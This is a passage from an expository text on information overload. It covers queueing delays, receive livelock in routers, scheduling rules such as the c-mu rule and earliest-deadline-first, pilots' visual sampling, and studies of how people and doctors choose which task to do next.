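| Abstracting | Processes inputs in less detail | The doctor reads only the summary line of each report |
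| Multiple channels | Divides inputs among several processors | A nurse takes the repeat prescriptions |
| Escape | Leaves, or cuts off the input | The doctor logs out, or gives up the job |

Omission and filtering both discard inputs, but omission discards whatever arrives when the person is too busy to process it. Filtering discards only unwanted kinds of input, so it requires a way to recognise them, and it saves less time if a doctor has to open each alert to do so. A doctor who abstracts, by reading only the summary lines, gets through every report but misses whatever the summaries leave out.

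Queuing is the only one of the seven responses that can preserve every input in full without extra staff. It works only if inputs later slow down, and even then the waits can be surprisingly long.

### Delay before capacity is reached

Utilisation, written $\rho$, is the arrival rate of inputs divided by the rate at which an agent can process them. A doctor who can deal with 10 messages an hour and receives 8 has a utilisation of 0.8, which leaves a fifth of the time free. If messages arrive at random and some take much longer than others, the average message still waits 24 minutes before the doctor opens it.

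The standard formula for this case is

$$\text{mean wait} = \frac{\rho}{\text{service rate} - \text{arrival rate}}.$$

It assumes one person who takes messages in order of arrival. Messages arrive independently of one another, and the time each one needs varies so much that having already spent ten minutes on a message says nothing about how much longer it will take. (Mathematicians call such service times exponential.)

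To derive the formula, let $p_n$ be the share of the time that there are $n$ messages in the inbox, including the one the doctor is reading. If the queue is not growing in the long run, it must go from $n$ messages to $n+1$ as often as it goes from $n+1$ back to $n$. It goes up at a rate of $8p_n$ an hour and down at a rate of $10p_{n+1}$, so $p_{n+1} = 0.8\,p_n$, which means each length of queue is 0.8 times as common as the one before. The average number of messages is then $\rho/(1-\rho)$, or 4. A new message has four others ahead of it on average, and at six minutes each they take 24 minutes.

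At 9.5 messages an hour there are 19 ahead of it, and the wait is 114 minutes. The doctor is still below capacity.

| Arrivals per hour | Utilisation | Mean wait, highly variable messages | Mean wait, six minutes for every message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 6 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 8 | 0.80 | 24 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 9 | 0.90 | 54 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 9.5 | 0.95 | 114 minutes | 57 minutes |
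| 9.9 | 0.99 | 594 minutes | 297 minutes |

Once the doctor is nearly fully occupied, halving the spare capacity roughly doubles the wait. The wait comes from irregularity, because if a message came exactly every seven and a half minutes and took exactly six, nobody would wait. With random arrivals, the doctor sometimes has nothing to do and cannot save those idle minutes for the next burst. Making every message take the same time halves the wait, as the last column shows, but random arrivals alone still make it grow steeply as the doctor nears full occupancy.

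These are long-run averages, and a queue that starts empty takes time to reach them. With 8 arrivals an hour, the wait settles over a day or two of work. With 9.5, it takes several weeks, on the order of 150 working hours. A clinic that tries out a new alert for a few days may wrongly conclude that its doctors can cope, and not find out until a month later.

When 11 messages arrive an hour and only 10 can be processed, the backlog grows by about one message an hour for as long as the load lasts, instead of settling around an average. After a forty-hour week it contains about forty messages, or four hours' work.

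Even then the doctor still reads 10 messages an hour. This kind of queue produces the first two stages of Miller's curve and a delay that grows without limit, but no fall in output. Useful output can fall, however, if messages go out of date. Suppose each message is worth reading only within an hour of its arrival. After ten hours of overload the wait reaches an hour, and from then on almost every message has expired by the time a doctor who reads in order of arrival gets to it. Reading the newest messages first would avoid this but would leave older ones waiting.

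### Why should output fall?

Miller attributed the fall to confusion, in which an organism struggling to keep up with a rising load temporarily stops functioning properly. Confusion certainly occurs, but if the fall is the only sign of it, the explanation is circular.

In a study of concept learning, Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin (1956) asked people to work out which features, such as colour or shape, defined a category, by choosing examples and learning whether each one belonged. With plenty of time, participants used orderly methods that guaranteed they would learn something from every choice. Under time pressure, they turned to riskier methods that worked quickly only if they were lucky. When the pressure increased further, some took in almost any available information, even more than they could use. Taylor suggested that this shift from systematic to random search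 might be what Miller called the confusional state. If so, overloaded people lose the method that made their work efficient.

Bergström (1995), in *Information input overload, does it exist?*, tested Miller's curve directly and got a different result. Seven individuals and five groups of students solved simple mathematical problems, with less time allowed for each successive problem. Both individuals and groups became confused at a critical speed, but their output then slowly rose again. Bergström concluded that output depends on emotional reactions and that the matter is more complicated than Miller had supposed. With so few participants the result is only suggestive, but output that recovers while the load is still increasing does not fit a steady decline towards zero.

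The deadlines offer a simpler explanation of both the confusion and the recovery. If a problem takes five seconds and a new one appears every four, a participant who attempts them all finishes none. One who skips every second problem has eight seconds for each of the others and solves half of the total. If a group discovered this after a period of failure, its output would collapse and then recover. The cat's neuron behaved the same way at 42 pulses a second.

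Switching between tasks can also reduce output. Suppose the doctor takes six minutes over each message, and a chime announces every new one. Each time it sounds, the doctor loses a minute looking up and finding the right place again. With 20 arrivals an hour, these interruptions take 20 minutes, which leaves enough time for 6.7 messages. With 40 arrivals the doctor gets through 3.3 messages, and with 60 none. Turning off the chime would bring the number back to 10.

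In a steady stream of signals, overlap causes mistakes as well as the delays of the psychological refractory period. Margaret Vince found in 1949 that people tapping a key in response to dots on a moving tape made errors and missed dots when a new one arrived before they had finished responding. In 1956 Jane and Norman Mackworth showed people up to twelve sources of information in separate windows, and performance worsened as the number of windows and the overlap between messages increased. But switching makes output fall as messages arrive faster only if the new arrivals force people to switch. Someone who finishes each message before looking at the next loses a fixed amount of time per message to switching, which lowers their maximum output but doesn't make output decline as more messages arrive.

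A computer's output can fall when it is overloaded. In the 1990s, engineers often used ordinary computers as routers, which receive small bundles of data called packets from one network and send them on to another. Mogul and Ramakrishnan (1996), in *Eliminating Receive Livelock in an Interrupt-driven Kernel*, measured one that forwarded at most 4,700 packets a second. When it also ran a program that screened packets for security, its forwarding rate began to fall once more than 2,000 packets arrived each second. At about 6,000 arrivals a second it forwarded none, although its processor was fully occupied.

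An arriving packet interrupted the processor, which moved the packet to a queue inside the computer and later checked it and sent it on. Interruptions had absolute priority, so when packets arrived fast enough, the processor never got to checking and sending them. The queue filled up and, as MIT CSAIL's *Frequently Asked Questions for Eliminating Receive Livelock in an Interrupt-Driven Kernel* explains, the computer discarded most new packets after doing the work of receiving them. Engineers call this receive livelock. Unlike a deadlock, it ends as soon as the load drops.

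A small model shows why output falls. Let $r$ be the time it takes to receive a packet and $f$ the time to finish handling it. If $a$ packets arrive each second, receiving them takes up a share $ar$ of the processor's time, and once it is fully occupied its output is

$$\text{output} = \frac{1 - ar}{f}.$$

Output peaks when the arrival rate $a$ is $1/(r+f)$ and falls to zero when $a = 1/r$, where $r$ is the time it takes to receive a packet and $f$ is the time it takes to forward one. If output peaks at 2,000 packets a second and reaches zero at 6,000, then $r$ is about 0.17 milliseconds and $f$ is about 0.33. At 4,000 arrivals a second, the processor spends two-thirds of its time receiving packets and forwards only 1,000 a second. The same formula applies to the doctor's chime, with $r$ at one minute and $f$ at six.

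Mogul and Ramakrishnan solved the problem by discarding packets before the computer had done any work on them, and by trying to finish every packet it accepted. In their first attempt, the software no longer dropped packets from the internal queue, but it spent so much time accepting packets that it never cleared the queue for sending, and output still fell almost to zero. They then made it switch to other work after every few packets. To protect the screening program, they made the computer stop accepting packets when that program's queue was 75% full and start again when it was down to 25%. Output then stayed at its peak no matter how fast packets arrived. They also had to cap the share of time spent on packets, because a router forwarding at full speed left no time for other programs.

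The model applies to people only when refusing an input takes time they could have spent finishing another. In a chain like Miller's nine-person organisation, the people at the front may relay signals that the last person has no time to use. This wastes their effort but doesn't slow down the last person, whose output can stay level. Output falls when the same person both receives inputs and finishes processing them, as a doctor does with alerts. It would not fall if the doctor could ignore unwanted alerts without spending any time on them, because $r$ would then be zero for those alerts.

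Researchers cannot tell from falling output alone whether participants were confused, switching or abandoning half-finished work. They would have to record how long participants spent on signals they never answered. For paced tasks like Bergström's, abandoned work is the simplest explanation, since it follows from the deadlines alone, and it explains why skipping some inputs early can raise output. Confusion may still stop people from seeing that they should skip.

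### Is there more to a person than input and output?

Taylor's main criticism was that Miller treated a person as a wire, whose output depends only on what comes in. He began with Laming's objection that reaction-time experiments do not measure Shannon's capacity, then drew on James Bair's classification of tasks as conserving, reducing or creating information. Pressing the button that matches an arrow conserves information, because anyone who sees the response can work out the signal. Adding up a column of figures reduces it. Eight random digits carry 26.6 bits, while their sum can carry no more than 6.2, so someone who adds perfectly "loses" over 20 bits. Saying whatever words a given word brings to mind creates information, because it draws on memory, and the output may be longer than the input.

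Miller's curve fits only the first kind of task. If the standard is to reproduce every signal, filtering and abstracting look like defences against overload, or partial failures. Taylor considered them a normal part of perception, which constantly discards most of what reaches the senses. Someone walking downstairs deep in thought needs to notice only where the steps change. Other information about the staircase is irrelevant, and counting it as input would imply that every walker is hopelessly overloaded.

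In *What's wrong with 'Behavioral Science'?*, a 1985 letter about Miller's book, Powers (2011) went further and denied that organisms have any fixed relation between input and output. Taylor, more moderately, accepted that output rises, levels off and falls in tasks where each signal calls for a set response, but attributed the limit to how fast people can organise and carry out actions rather than to information as such.

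Taylor proposed that the greater danger was what he called program overload, in which people take on more activities than they can complete. Better communications bring people more messages and also involve them in more dealings with others at the same time. Each new activity seems attractive, and people underestimate how much time it will eventually take. He thought people screen out unwanted messages quite well, as Milgram's city dwellers did, but are far worse at limiting their commitments.

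The evidence for this was thin. Taylor relied mainly on a psychiatrist's article about the excess of attractive stimuli in rich societies and on Bruner's experiments, and he himself called for more research. But program overload is easy to describe in terms of queues. A doctor who joins three committees receives three more streams of messages, most of which require an answer. Utilisation rises just as it would with more alerts, and a better filter does little to reduce it because the doctor has agreed to handle these messages.

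## Which input should be processed first?

Milgram's overloaded person must either process input A while B waits or drop one of them. Milgram did not ask which choice is better, but a person can find the best one if they know how long each input takes and how much is lost by delaying it. A priority rule determines which waiting input an agent processes next and which it drops. Researchers studying factory production worked out the main rules in the 1950s, for a single machine with several jobs waiting.

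### Delay cost and processing time

Suppose that A takes a doctor 30 minutes and causes a loss of 60 for every hour until it is finished, while B takes 10 minutes and causes a loss of 30 an hour. (The loss can be in money or any other unit, as long as it is the same for both.) Starting with B gives a smaller total loss, even though delaying A causes twice as much loss per hour. If B goes first, the loss is 5 for B and 40 for A, which ends after 40 minutes, for a total of 45. If A goes first, the loss is 30 for A and 20 for B, for a total of 50.

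Processing one input first delays the other. Starting with A would delay B for half an hour, a loss of 15 at 30 an hour, while starting with B would delay A for ten minutes, a loss of only 10 at 60 an hour.

To get a general rule, let inputs 1 and 2 have delay costs $c_1$ and $c_2$ per hour and processing times $p_1$ and $p_2$. Putting 1 first makes 2 wait for $p_1$, at a cost of $c_2 p_1$. Putting 2 first costs $c_1 p_2$. Input 1 should therefore go first if $c_2 p_1 < c_1 p_2$, which is the same as

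$$\frac{c_1}{p_1} > \frac{c_2}{p_2}.$$

For A the ratio is 60 divided by half an hour, or 120, and for B it is 30 divided by a sixth of an hour, or 180.

The same comparison gives the best order for a queue of any length. Swapping two neighbours doesn't affect the other inputs, because the pair takes the same total time in either order. Whenever the neighbour with the lower ratio is in front, swapping the two reduces the total cost, so the order with the lowest total cost must run from the highest ratio to the lowest. Mathematicians call this an exchange argument. Lecture notes from Columbia University recommend it for discovering rules as well as proving them, by swapping two jobs and working out what has to be true for the swap to help.

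W. E. Smith published this rule in 1956. Queueing theorists call it the $c\mu$ rule, where $\mu = 1/p$ is the number of inputs an agent can process per hour. According to *An asymptotic optimality result for the multiclass queue with finite buffers* (2014), Smith, and later Cox and Smith, showed that the rule is exactly optimal when costs build up steadily with time.

The rule needs only rough estimates of processing time. *Turnpike Heuristics for Stochastic Scheduling and Control of Queueing Networks*, the summary of a research project at Georgia Tech, reports that ranking jobs by their expected times is nearly optimal even when several machines share the work. Inputs that depend on one another are harder to handle, as when a doctor can't answer a patient's question before reading the test result. *Elements of Scheduling* (2020), a textbook, extends Smith's rule to some such cases, but with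 arbitrary dependencies the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly.

### Shortest first and first come, first served

If delay is equally harmful for every input, the $c\mu$ rule reduces to taking the shortest first. Lecture notes from Dartmouth prove this with the same swap. Moving a 10-minute job ahead of a 30-minute one, for example, reduces the sum of their completion times by 20 minutes. When new jobs arrive during the work, always working on the job with the least time *remaining* minimizes average delay. The 1968 letter *A Proof of the Optimality of the Shortest Remaining Processing Time Discipline* gives a proof.

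Processing the shortest job first can perform badly when delay costs differ. In Columbia's example, four jobs take 1, 3, 7 and 10 units of time and cost 1, 2, 1 and 20 per unit of delay. Taking the shortest first costs 440 in total. The $c\mu$ rule starts with the longest job, which has the highest ratio of delay cost to processing time (2), and costs 260.

First come, first served requires no estimates. Chiarandini, in *Single Machine Models*, notes that it tends to reduce the variation in waiting times. This matters if harm grows faster than the wait. For example, if harm grows with the square of the wait, two patients who wait 20 minutes each suffer 800 units of harm in total, while one who waits 10 minutes and one who waits 30 suffer 1,000. *Improving Upon the generalized c-mu rule* (2025) proves that first come, first served is the best order within a type of job, provided that the time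 already spent on a job does not help predict how much is left. If the agent can tell short jobs from long ones, doing the shorter ones first may work better.

### Deadlines

Many inputs have a deadline rather than a loss that grows steadily while they wait. The natural rule is to process the input with the earliest deadline first, and J. R. Jackson showed in 1955 that this minimizes the maximum lateness. If any order can meet all the deadlines in a waiting batch, this one does.

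Doing tasks in order of deadline can fail badly when there is slightly too much to do. Suppose that at nine o'clock a doctor has four reports to write, due at ten, eleven, twelve and one, and each takes an hour. In that order, every report is on time. Now add a form that takes half an hour and is due at 9.45. The form goes first and is on time, but each report is then half an hour late. The doctor meets one deadline out of five, but would have met four by leaving out the form.

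A method that J. M. Moore published in 1968 avoids this. The doctor goes through the tasks in order of deadline and, whenever one would be late, drops the longest task accepted so far. Here the doctor would keep the form, drop the first report and finish the other three on time. This method always maximizes the number of tasks finished on time, but it treats all of them as equally important.

Computer engineers worry about the same failure, because late results can be useless to a machine. *Improving rewards in overloaded real-time systems* (2018) describes one measure of it, the share of time during an overload spent on tasks that finish by their deadlines. For the doctor who starts with the form, that share is half an hour out of four and a half hours, or 11%.

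When the overload continues, one late task can make the next one late, and so on. *TempoNet* (2026), a paper on computer scheduling, notes that earliest deadline first may miss almost every deadline when tasks recur at regular intervals. This is far more than necessary. At a utilisation of $\rho = 1.25$, an agent has time for 80% of the work, so it has to miss only $1 - 1/\rho$, or 20%.

Rules that allow for overload do better, but an agent that can't foresee new arrivals may still commit to the wrong task. *Optimal Deadline Scheduling with Commitment* (2011) cites a proof that no such rule can guarantee more than a quarter of what perfect foresight would achieve, and some rules reach that limit. *Improving rewards in overloaded real-time systems* points out that the arrival patterns behind this worst case may be extremely rare, and that two rules with the same guarantee can perform very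 differently in practice.

### When overload is permanent

If 11 messages arrive every hour and a doctor can process only 10, the doctor will never get to at least one in eleven, whatever the order. The harm done by each hour of delay is then a poor guide to which message to process first, because some delays never end. Instead, the doctor has to compare the harm of never processing each message.

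Suppose that a doctor has an hour a day for messages and receives 90 minutes' worth, as follows.

| Kind of message | Number a day | Minutes each | Value of each | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | 10 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Prescription requests | 10 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Copies of letters | 20 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The best plan is to process all the results and prescription requests, which takes 50 minutes, and to spend the last ten minutes on five of the letters, for a total value of 95. If the doctor reads a letter while a test result is waiting, each minute moved from the letter to the result adds 1.5 to the total. The same exchange improves any plan that leaves out a kind of input with a higher value per minute in favour of one with a lower value per minute.

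The other fifteen letters are worth reading, but the doctor has no time left for them. Ten more minutes a day would add 5 to the value gained, so an extra minute is worth 0.5. The doctor should therefore ignore any new kind of message worth only 0.4 a minute. If the results and prescription requests both stopped coming, the letters would take up only 40 minutes of the hour, and the new messages would be worth reading in the time left.

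The plan is exactly right only if the doctor can divide the work finely. Suppose the hour could go to one 40-minute task worth 80 or to two 30-minute tasks worth 54 each. The long task ranks first because it has the higher value per minute, but neither of the others fits in the remaining 20 minutes, so the doctor gains 80 instead of 108. The loss from following the ranking is always less than the value of the first task that does not fit, so it is small for an inbox full of short messages.

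Some inputs are worth processing in part. *Improving rewards in overloaded real-time systems* describes models that split each job into a mandatory part and an optional part. A doctor could read the conclusion of every report and leave the rest for quiet days, a deliberate form of what James G. Miller called abstracting.

Urgency and value can also conflict. A doctor may lose little by ignoring an invitation that expires at noon, even though it is worthless after that. A slightly abnormal test result can wait a week, but not indefinitely. Ranking inputs by how much is lost by delaying them always puts the invitation first, and under permanent overload a steady supply of invitations would keep the doctor from getting to the results.

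### The cost of sorting and switching

Someone has to identify each input before ranking it, which takes time. If A and B arrive in random order and the doctor takes them as they come, the average cost is 47.5, against 45 for the best order, so sorting saves 2.5. But sorting delays both inputs, which together cost 1.5 per minute of delay, so it is worthwhile only if it takes less than 100 seconds, or 50 seconds per input. The limit per input stays the same for a longer queue with equal numbers of each kind, because the saving and the cost of the delay both grow with the square of the number waiting.

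Sorting by simple cues such as the sender's name is faster but less accurate. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) studies queues sorted by an error-prone prediction model and shows how to correct the $c\mu$ rule when the queue is close to capacity. The corrected rule uses the average delay cost of the inputs that receive each label, including the mislabeled ones.

Suppose each hour of delay causes a loss of 60 for an urgent message and 10 for a routine one, and that messages labelled urgent take 30 minutes to process on average and those labelled routine take 6. If the labels were always right, dividing the hourly loss by the processing time in hours would give 120 for the urgent pile and 100 for the routine pile, so the urgent pile should go first. But if a fifth of the messages labelled urgent are routine and a twentieth of those labelled routine are urgent, the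 average hourly losses are 50 and 12.5. The ratios become 100 and 125, so the pile labelled routine should go first.

B may also arrive while the doctor is treating A. If the doctor can switch without losing any time, the $c\mu$ rule still applies, using the time A has left. Interrupting A for ten minutes costs 10, and finishing A first costs 0.5 for each minute B waits, so the doctor should interrupt if A has more than 20 minutes left.

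Now suppose the doctor needs five minutes to get back into A after interrupting it. The penalty for interrupting is then 15, so interrupting is worthwhile only if A has more than 30 minutes left, which it never does. If other inputs are waiting behind A, interrupting is even less worthwhile, because the extra five minutes delay them too.

Doing similar inputs together saves switching time, but the best order can be hard to find. According to the online guide *Single machine scheduling*, if switching time depends on which two tasks are next to each other, finding the order that finishes soonest is equivalent to the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest route through a set of cities. That problem is also NP-hard.

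### Inputs that never get their turn

A priority rule moves waiting time from some inputs to others. The earlier doctor, who can process 10 messages an hour of highly variable length and receives 9, keeps them waiting 54 minutes on average. If six of the nine have priority, the standard formulas give them an average wait of 13.5 minutes and the other three 135 minutes. The overall average is still 54 minutes, because changing the order does not reduce the work. At 9.9 arrivals an hour, with the same proportions, priority messages wait about 17 minutes and the others about 29 hours. The same pattern holds generally close to capacity, where, as *An asymptotic optimality result for the multiclass queue with finite buffers* notes, almost the whole queue consists of the lowest-priority class. If priority messages alone fill the doctor's time, the others wait forever, which engineers call starvation.

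Starvation is the best outcome if the estimates of the harm from delay are right and delay never becomes more harmful. More often, delaying an input for a day is harmless but delaying it for a month is harmful, and the remedy is to let priority rise with waiting time. The queueing theorist Leonard Kleinrock studied a rule under which each class gains priority at its own rate. If urgent messages gain four points an hour and letters gain one, a letter that has waited five hours goes ahead of an urgent message that has waited one. Under J. R. Jackson's version, all inputs gain priority at the same rate, but some start with higher priority. Neither rule adds capacity, so if overload is permanent and the agent drops nothing, waits grow without limit for at least some inputs.

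### How often to look

A pilot watching a panel of dials has to decide how often to look at each one, because the readings go out of date. Senders (1964), in *The Human Operator as a Monitor and Controller*, treated the operator as a single channel that samples many sources in turn, since the eyes can look at only one place at a time.

His theory starts from a theorem of Shannon's. If a signal contains no movement faster than $W$ cycles a second, evenly spaced readings at a rate of $2W$ a second are enough to reconstruct all of it. A dial with a $W$ of 0.2 therefore needs a look every 2.5 seconds. Senders assumed that the length of a look follows the Hick-Hyman law, so that the share of the operator's time that a dial takes up is

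$$2W\left(K \log_2 \frac{A}{E} + C\right).$$

Here $A$ is the typical size of the dial's movements, $E$ is the error the operator can tolerate, $K$ is the time per bit and $C$ is the time needed to move the eyes. If $K$ is 0.2 seconds, $C$ is 0.1 seconds and the operator has to read the dial to within a quarter of its typical movement, a look takes 0.5 seconds and the dial takes up 20% of the operator's time. Five such dials would occupy the operator fully. The operator's utilisation is the sum of these shares across all the dials, and a designer could calculate it before building the panel.

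Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, tested the theory on high-school students. Each student watched six dials and pressed a switch when any pointer went past a limit. The researchers estimated that a look takes about 0.4 seconds, including the eye movement, which allows 2.5 looks a second, and they chose signals that would need 2.4 looks a second. After the students had practiced for about ten hours, the researchers filmed their eyes. On film, two looks in a row at the same dial look the same as one long look, so the researchers corrected the counts by assuming that each look lands on a dial at random, with probability proportional to its $W$. Three students gave usable results.

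| Fastest movement of the dial, $W$ (cycles per second) | Looks per second, predicted | Looks per second, observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

As predicted, the students looked more often at faster dials, but each extra cycle per second added 1.34 looks instead of the predicted 2. They looked at the slowest dial almost four times as often as they needed to, at the expense of the fastest. In similar data from 1954, each extra cycle per second added 2.4 looks, slightly more than predicted.

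Senders and his colleagues suggested that students might forget what the slowest dial had last shown, because it needed checking only about every 15 seconds. The fast signals may also have been easier to predict than truly random ones, because the experimenters made them by adding regular waves together.

An accident gave some evidence about how people use spare capacity. For one student, the dial that should have moved fastest did not move. She looked at it 20 times in the first minute, 12 times in the second and not at all in the tenth. She spread the time she saved fairly evenly over the other five dials.

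The theory also asks too much of the students, who had to notice extreme readings and not to reconstruct the whole signal. For this purpose the next look should depend on the last reading. Suppose that a dial's reading is $Y$, that its normal value is zero with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and that $r$ is the correlation between readings some time apart. The best prediction for the later reading is $rY$, with a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$. The observer should look again when

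$$rY + n\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2} = L,$$

where $L$ is the limit and $n$ depends on the risk the observer will accept. Suppose the limit is one standard deviation above normal, the acceptable risk is 10% and the correlation fades exponentially with a time constant of ten seconds. After a normal reading the observer can wait 4.7 seconds, but after a reading halfway to the limit only 1 second.

Carbonell (1966), in *A Queueing Model of Many-Instrument Visual Sampling*, brought in the cost of missing something. In his model, the instruments queue for the pilot's attention. Each has a cost $c$ of passing its danger limit unnoticed and a probability $P$ of having done so, which grows from the moment the pilot looks away. The pilot looks next at the instrument with the largest

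$$c\,\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

Every look takes 0.4 seconds in the model, so processing time does not affect the ranking. The formula also ensures that no instrument is ignored indefinitely, because the score grows without limit as the probability $P$ approaches 1. For example, an instrument with a cost of 10 and a probability of 0.1 scores 1.1, while one with a cost of 1 scores 1.5 once its probability reaches 0.6.

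Three pilots then flew landing approaches in a ground simulator while researchers recorded their eye movements. Senders, Carbonell and Ward (1969), in *Human Visual Sampling Processes*, found that the simpler theory, which predicts $2W$ looks a second, worked for some pilots and some phases of flight. One pilot's looks matched it well during a turn, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.95, but on the final approach the correlations were mostly negative, as low as −0.49. A pilot who watches an instrument closely corrects every small deviation, so its needle hardly moves. The theory therefore predicts few looks at the instruments the pilot watches most.

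Carbonell's model can handle this, because it depends on how far an instrument *might* drift without the pilot's corrections. Carbonell, Ward and Senders (1968), in *A Queueing Model of Visual Sampling Experimental Validation*, reported that the model's simulated looks correlated well with the pilots' real ones. But the study had only three pilots, and nobody can observe the costs in the formula directly. The 1969 report suggests inferring them from where a pilot looks, but the model could then fit even a pilot whose priorities were wrong.

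## Which inputs do people process first?

People tend to start with inputs that are easy, noticeable or about to expire. These choices are often close to those the best priority rules would make, but they can also lead to poor results. Researchers have studied them in laboratories, hospitals and e-mail archives.

### Selecting what to hear and see

Donald Broadbent (1954), in *The Role of Auditory Localization in Attention and Memory Span*, played lists of six digits to Royal Navy sailors through headphones. The digits arrived in pairs, one to each ear, with half a second between pairs. For example, the left ear might hear 7, 2, 3 while the right ear heard 2, 1, 5. The sailors could write the digits down in any order. They got 62% of the lists right by writing down all the digits from one ear before any from the other, and 5% in any other order. When both ears heard the same six digits one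 after another, they got 93% right.

In another test, the sailors had to write the pairs in the order they arrived. They did badly when the pairs came half a second or a second apart, but 11 of the 12 did considerably better at two seconds. Broadbent inferred that shifting attention to the other ear and back takes between one and two seconds. If so, taking one ear at a time is the best order for fast digits, because it needs only one shift while the other ear's three digits wait briefly in memory.

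People notice some sounds even when they are attending to something else. In 1959 Neville Moray had people repeat aloud a message they heard in one ear, and about a third of them noticed their own name in the other ear.

Later experiments on vision examined how what people notice depends on their goals and on salience, the degree to which an object stands out from its surroundings. In 1992 Jan Theeuwes asked people to find the one circle among several diamonds. They took slightly longer if one of the diamonds was a different colour from everything else, although they knew that colour was irrelevant. Charles Folk and colleagues argued the same year that a striking object distracts people only if it shares a feature they are looking for. Researchers still dispute how far goals can override salience.

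Past reward also affects what people notice first. Brian Anderson and colleagues (2011) paid people to find red or green circles, with one colour usually earning more than the other. The participants then searched for an odd shape, with no reward for colour. They were still slower when another shape had the formerly well-paid colour. A doctor may likewise keep opening certain kinds of message first after the reasons for doing so are gone.

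### Adapting to the city

Milgram's 1970 essay listed six ways in which city dwellers deal with overload:

- They spend less time on each input, as a hurried cashier does.
- They ignore inputs of low priority, such as a drunk lying on the pavement.
- They shift work to the other party. New York's bus drivers, for example, stopped giving change, so passengers had to bring the exact fare.
- They block inputs, with an unlisted telephone number or an unfriendly expression.
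- They keep their dealings with others superficial.
- They set up institutions to absorb inputs, such as welfare departments that deal with people who would otherwise beg in the street.

Most of these resemble James G. Miller's adjustment processes, but shifting work to the other party does not reduce the total amount of work. For example, when a driver stops counting out change, the passenger has to find the right coins.

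Milgram's students tested the idea by ringing doorbells and asking to use the telephone. Each of the four students got into at least twice as many homes in small towns as in Manhattan. But Manhattan residents also had more reason to fear crime, which would keep doors closed whether or not anyone was overloaded.

The three studies that McCauley discussed only partly supported Milgram's hypothesis. City people avoided a stranger whom people in a suburb or small town would talk to. However, neither group felt much overloaded, and the city people had fewer but longer contacts with friends and acquaintances than the townspeople did. McCauley concluded that the hypothesis was too general.

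Charles Korte and colleagues (1975) compared busy and quiet spots in Dutch cities and towns. People were less helpful to strangers in the busy spots, but no less helpful in cities than in towns. This suggests that people respond to the inputs around them at the time, and it fits less well with the idea that city life makes people permanently indifferent.

### Deciding in a hurry

In 1988, John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson studied how people use information when they have too little time to consider all of it. Participants chose among four gambles, each with four possible payoffs. They had to uncover each number on a computer screen with a mouse, so the researchers could see what people looked at, in what order and for how long.

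With 25 seconds for each choice, participants mainly spent less time on each number, and they became somewhat more selective. With 15 seconds, they also switched from assessing one gamble at a time to comparing all the gambles on a single feature, such as the payoff for the most likely outcome.

The switch makes sense. The four gambles shared the same four probabilities, so a full comparison involved 20 numbers and 16 multiplications. Someone who found the likeliest outcome and compared its four payoffs needed only eight numbers and no multiplication. In simulations by Payne and his colleagues, this shortcut achieved about 90% of a full comparison's gain over random choice when one outcome was much likelier than the rest, but about 70% when the probabilities were similar. When the simulations set tight time limits, some simple rules did better than a full comparison that ran out of time.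 Simplifying under pressure can therefore be the best use of limited capacity, as long as the person keeps the most important information.

### Which task comes next?

In 1972 the pilots of an L-1011 airliner became so absorbed in a possible landing gear fault that they stopped monitoring their altitude, and the plane crashed into the Florida Everglades. Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria (2015), in *Discrete task switching in overload*, cite this accident as an extreme example of people's tendency to stay on their current task. In their strategic task overload management model, people choose at each moment whether to stay on that task or switch to a waiting one. A waiting task is more attractive if it is easy, interesting, important or salient, and people are more reluctant to leave a current task that is interesting or important.

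Two of the model's weights come from experiments. The researchers collected 25 estimates of how often people switched tasks when they had the choice, which ranged from 28% to 48%. On average, people stayed on the same task about 60% of the time. In eleven experiments, they picked the easier of two tasks 63% of the time. There was too little evidence to put numbers on the other influences, so the model gives only their direction.

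Staying with the current task is sensible when switching takes time, and choosing easier tasks often comes close to following the $c\mu$ rule, since easy tasks tend to be short. But that rule also considers how much harm delay does, and people seem to give importance surprisingly little weight. In an experiment reported in *Workload overload modeling* (Gutzwiller, Wickens and Clegg, 2014), people could switch freely among four tasks, and priority only slightly influenced their choices. Later work in the same laboratory found that people preferred an easy, salient task to one they rated as more interesting and more important.

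These figures may not apply to a busy cockpit or clinic. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that many of the experiments did not overload participants and that most of the data came from decisions made within about a second. Many of the experiments also had participants do two tasks equally often and in random order, which may affect how often people switch between them.

Moray and three colleagues proposed in 1991 that researchers should judge operators against scheduling theory, which provides rules such as "earliest deadline first". Their participants did not reliably discover the best order by themselves.

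Rusou, Amar and Ayal (2020), in *The psychology of task management*, compared people's choices with the best strategy in a simpler experiment. Israeli students had 15 minutes to look up apartment data in a price list, and more tasks than they could finish. A small task required three items and earned one point, while a large one required nine items and earned four. Large tasks earned a third more points per item, so students who wanted the most points should have concentrated on them.

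The researchers told some students to start with small tasks, told others to start with large ones, and left the rest free to choose.

| Instruction | Tasks finished | Items found | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with small tasks | 8.5 | 26.1 | 8.8 |
| Free choice | 5.4 | 28.9 | 11.7 |
| Start with large tasks | 3.9 | 34.2 | 15.2 |

Students who started with large tasks earned 72% more than those who started with small ones. Only part of the difference came from better pay per item. They also found 31% more items, perhaps because each new apartment took some time to set up, whatever its size.

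Of the 41 students who could choose, 22 started with a small task, which is no more than chance would produce. In a second study, 89 of 136 (65%) started with a small task, and they averaged 7.7 points against 11.3 for the others. They also tended to continue with small tasks, so they were not just warming up. Students who described themselves as logical thinkers on a questionnaire chose fewer small tasks and earned more.

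### Radiologists and emergency physicians

Doctors also prefer short tasks when they choose their next case. Ibanez, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *Discretionary Task Ordering*, analysed 2.4 million diagnoses by radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. Each scan went to a radiologist's queue at random, which made it easier to separate the effect of the doctors' choices from that of the cases they received. The radiologists often read scans out of queue order, favouring those similar to the last one and those they expected to finish quickly.

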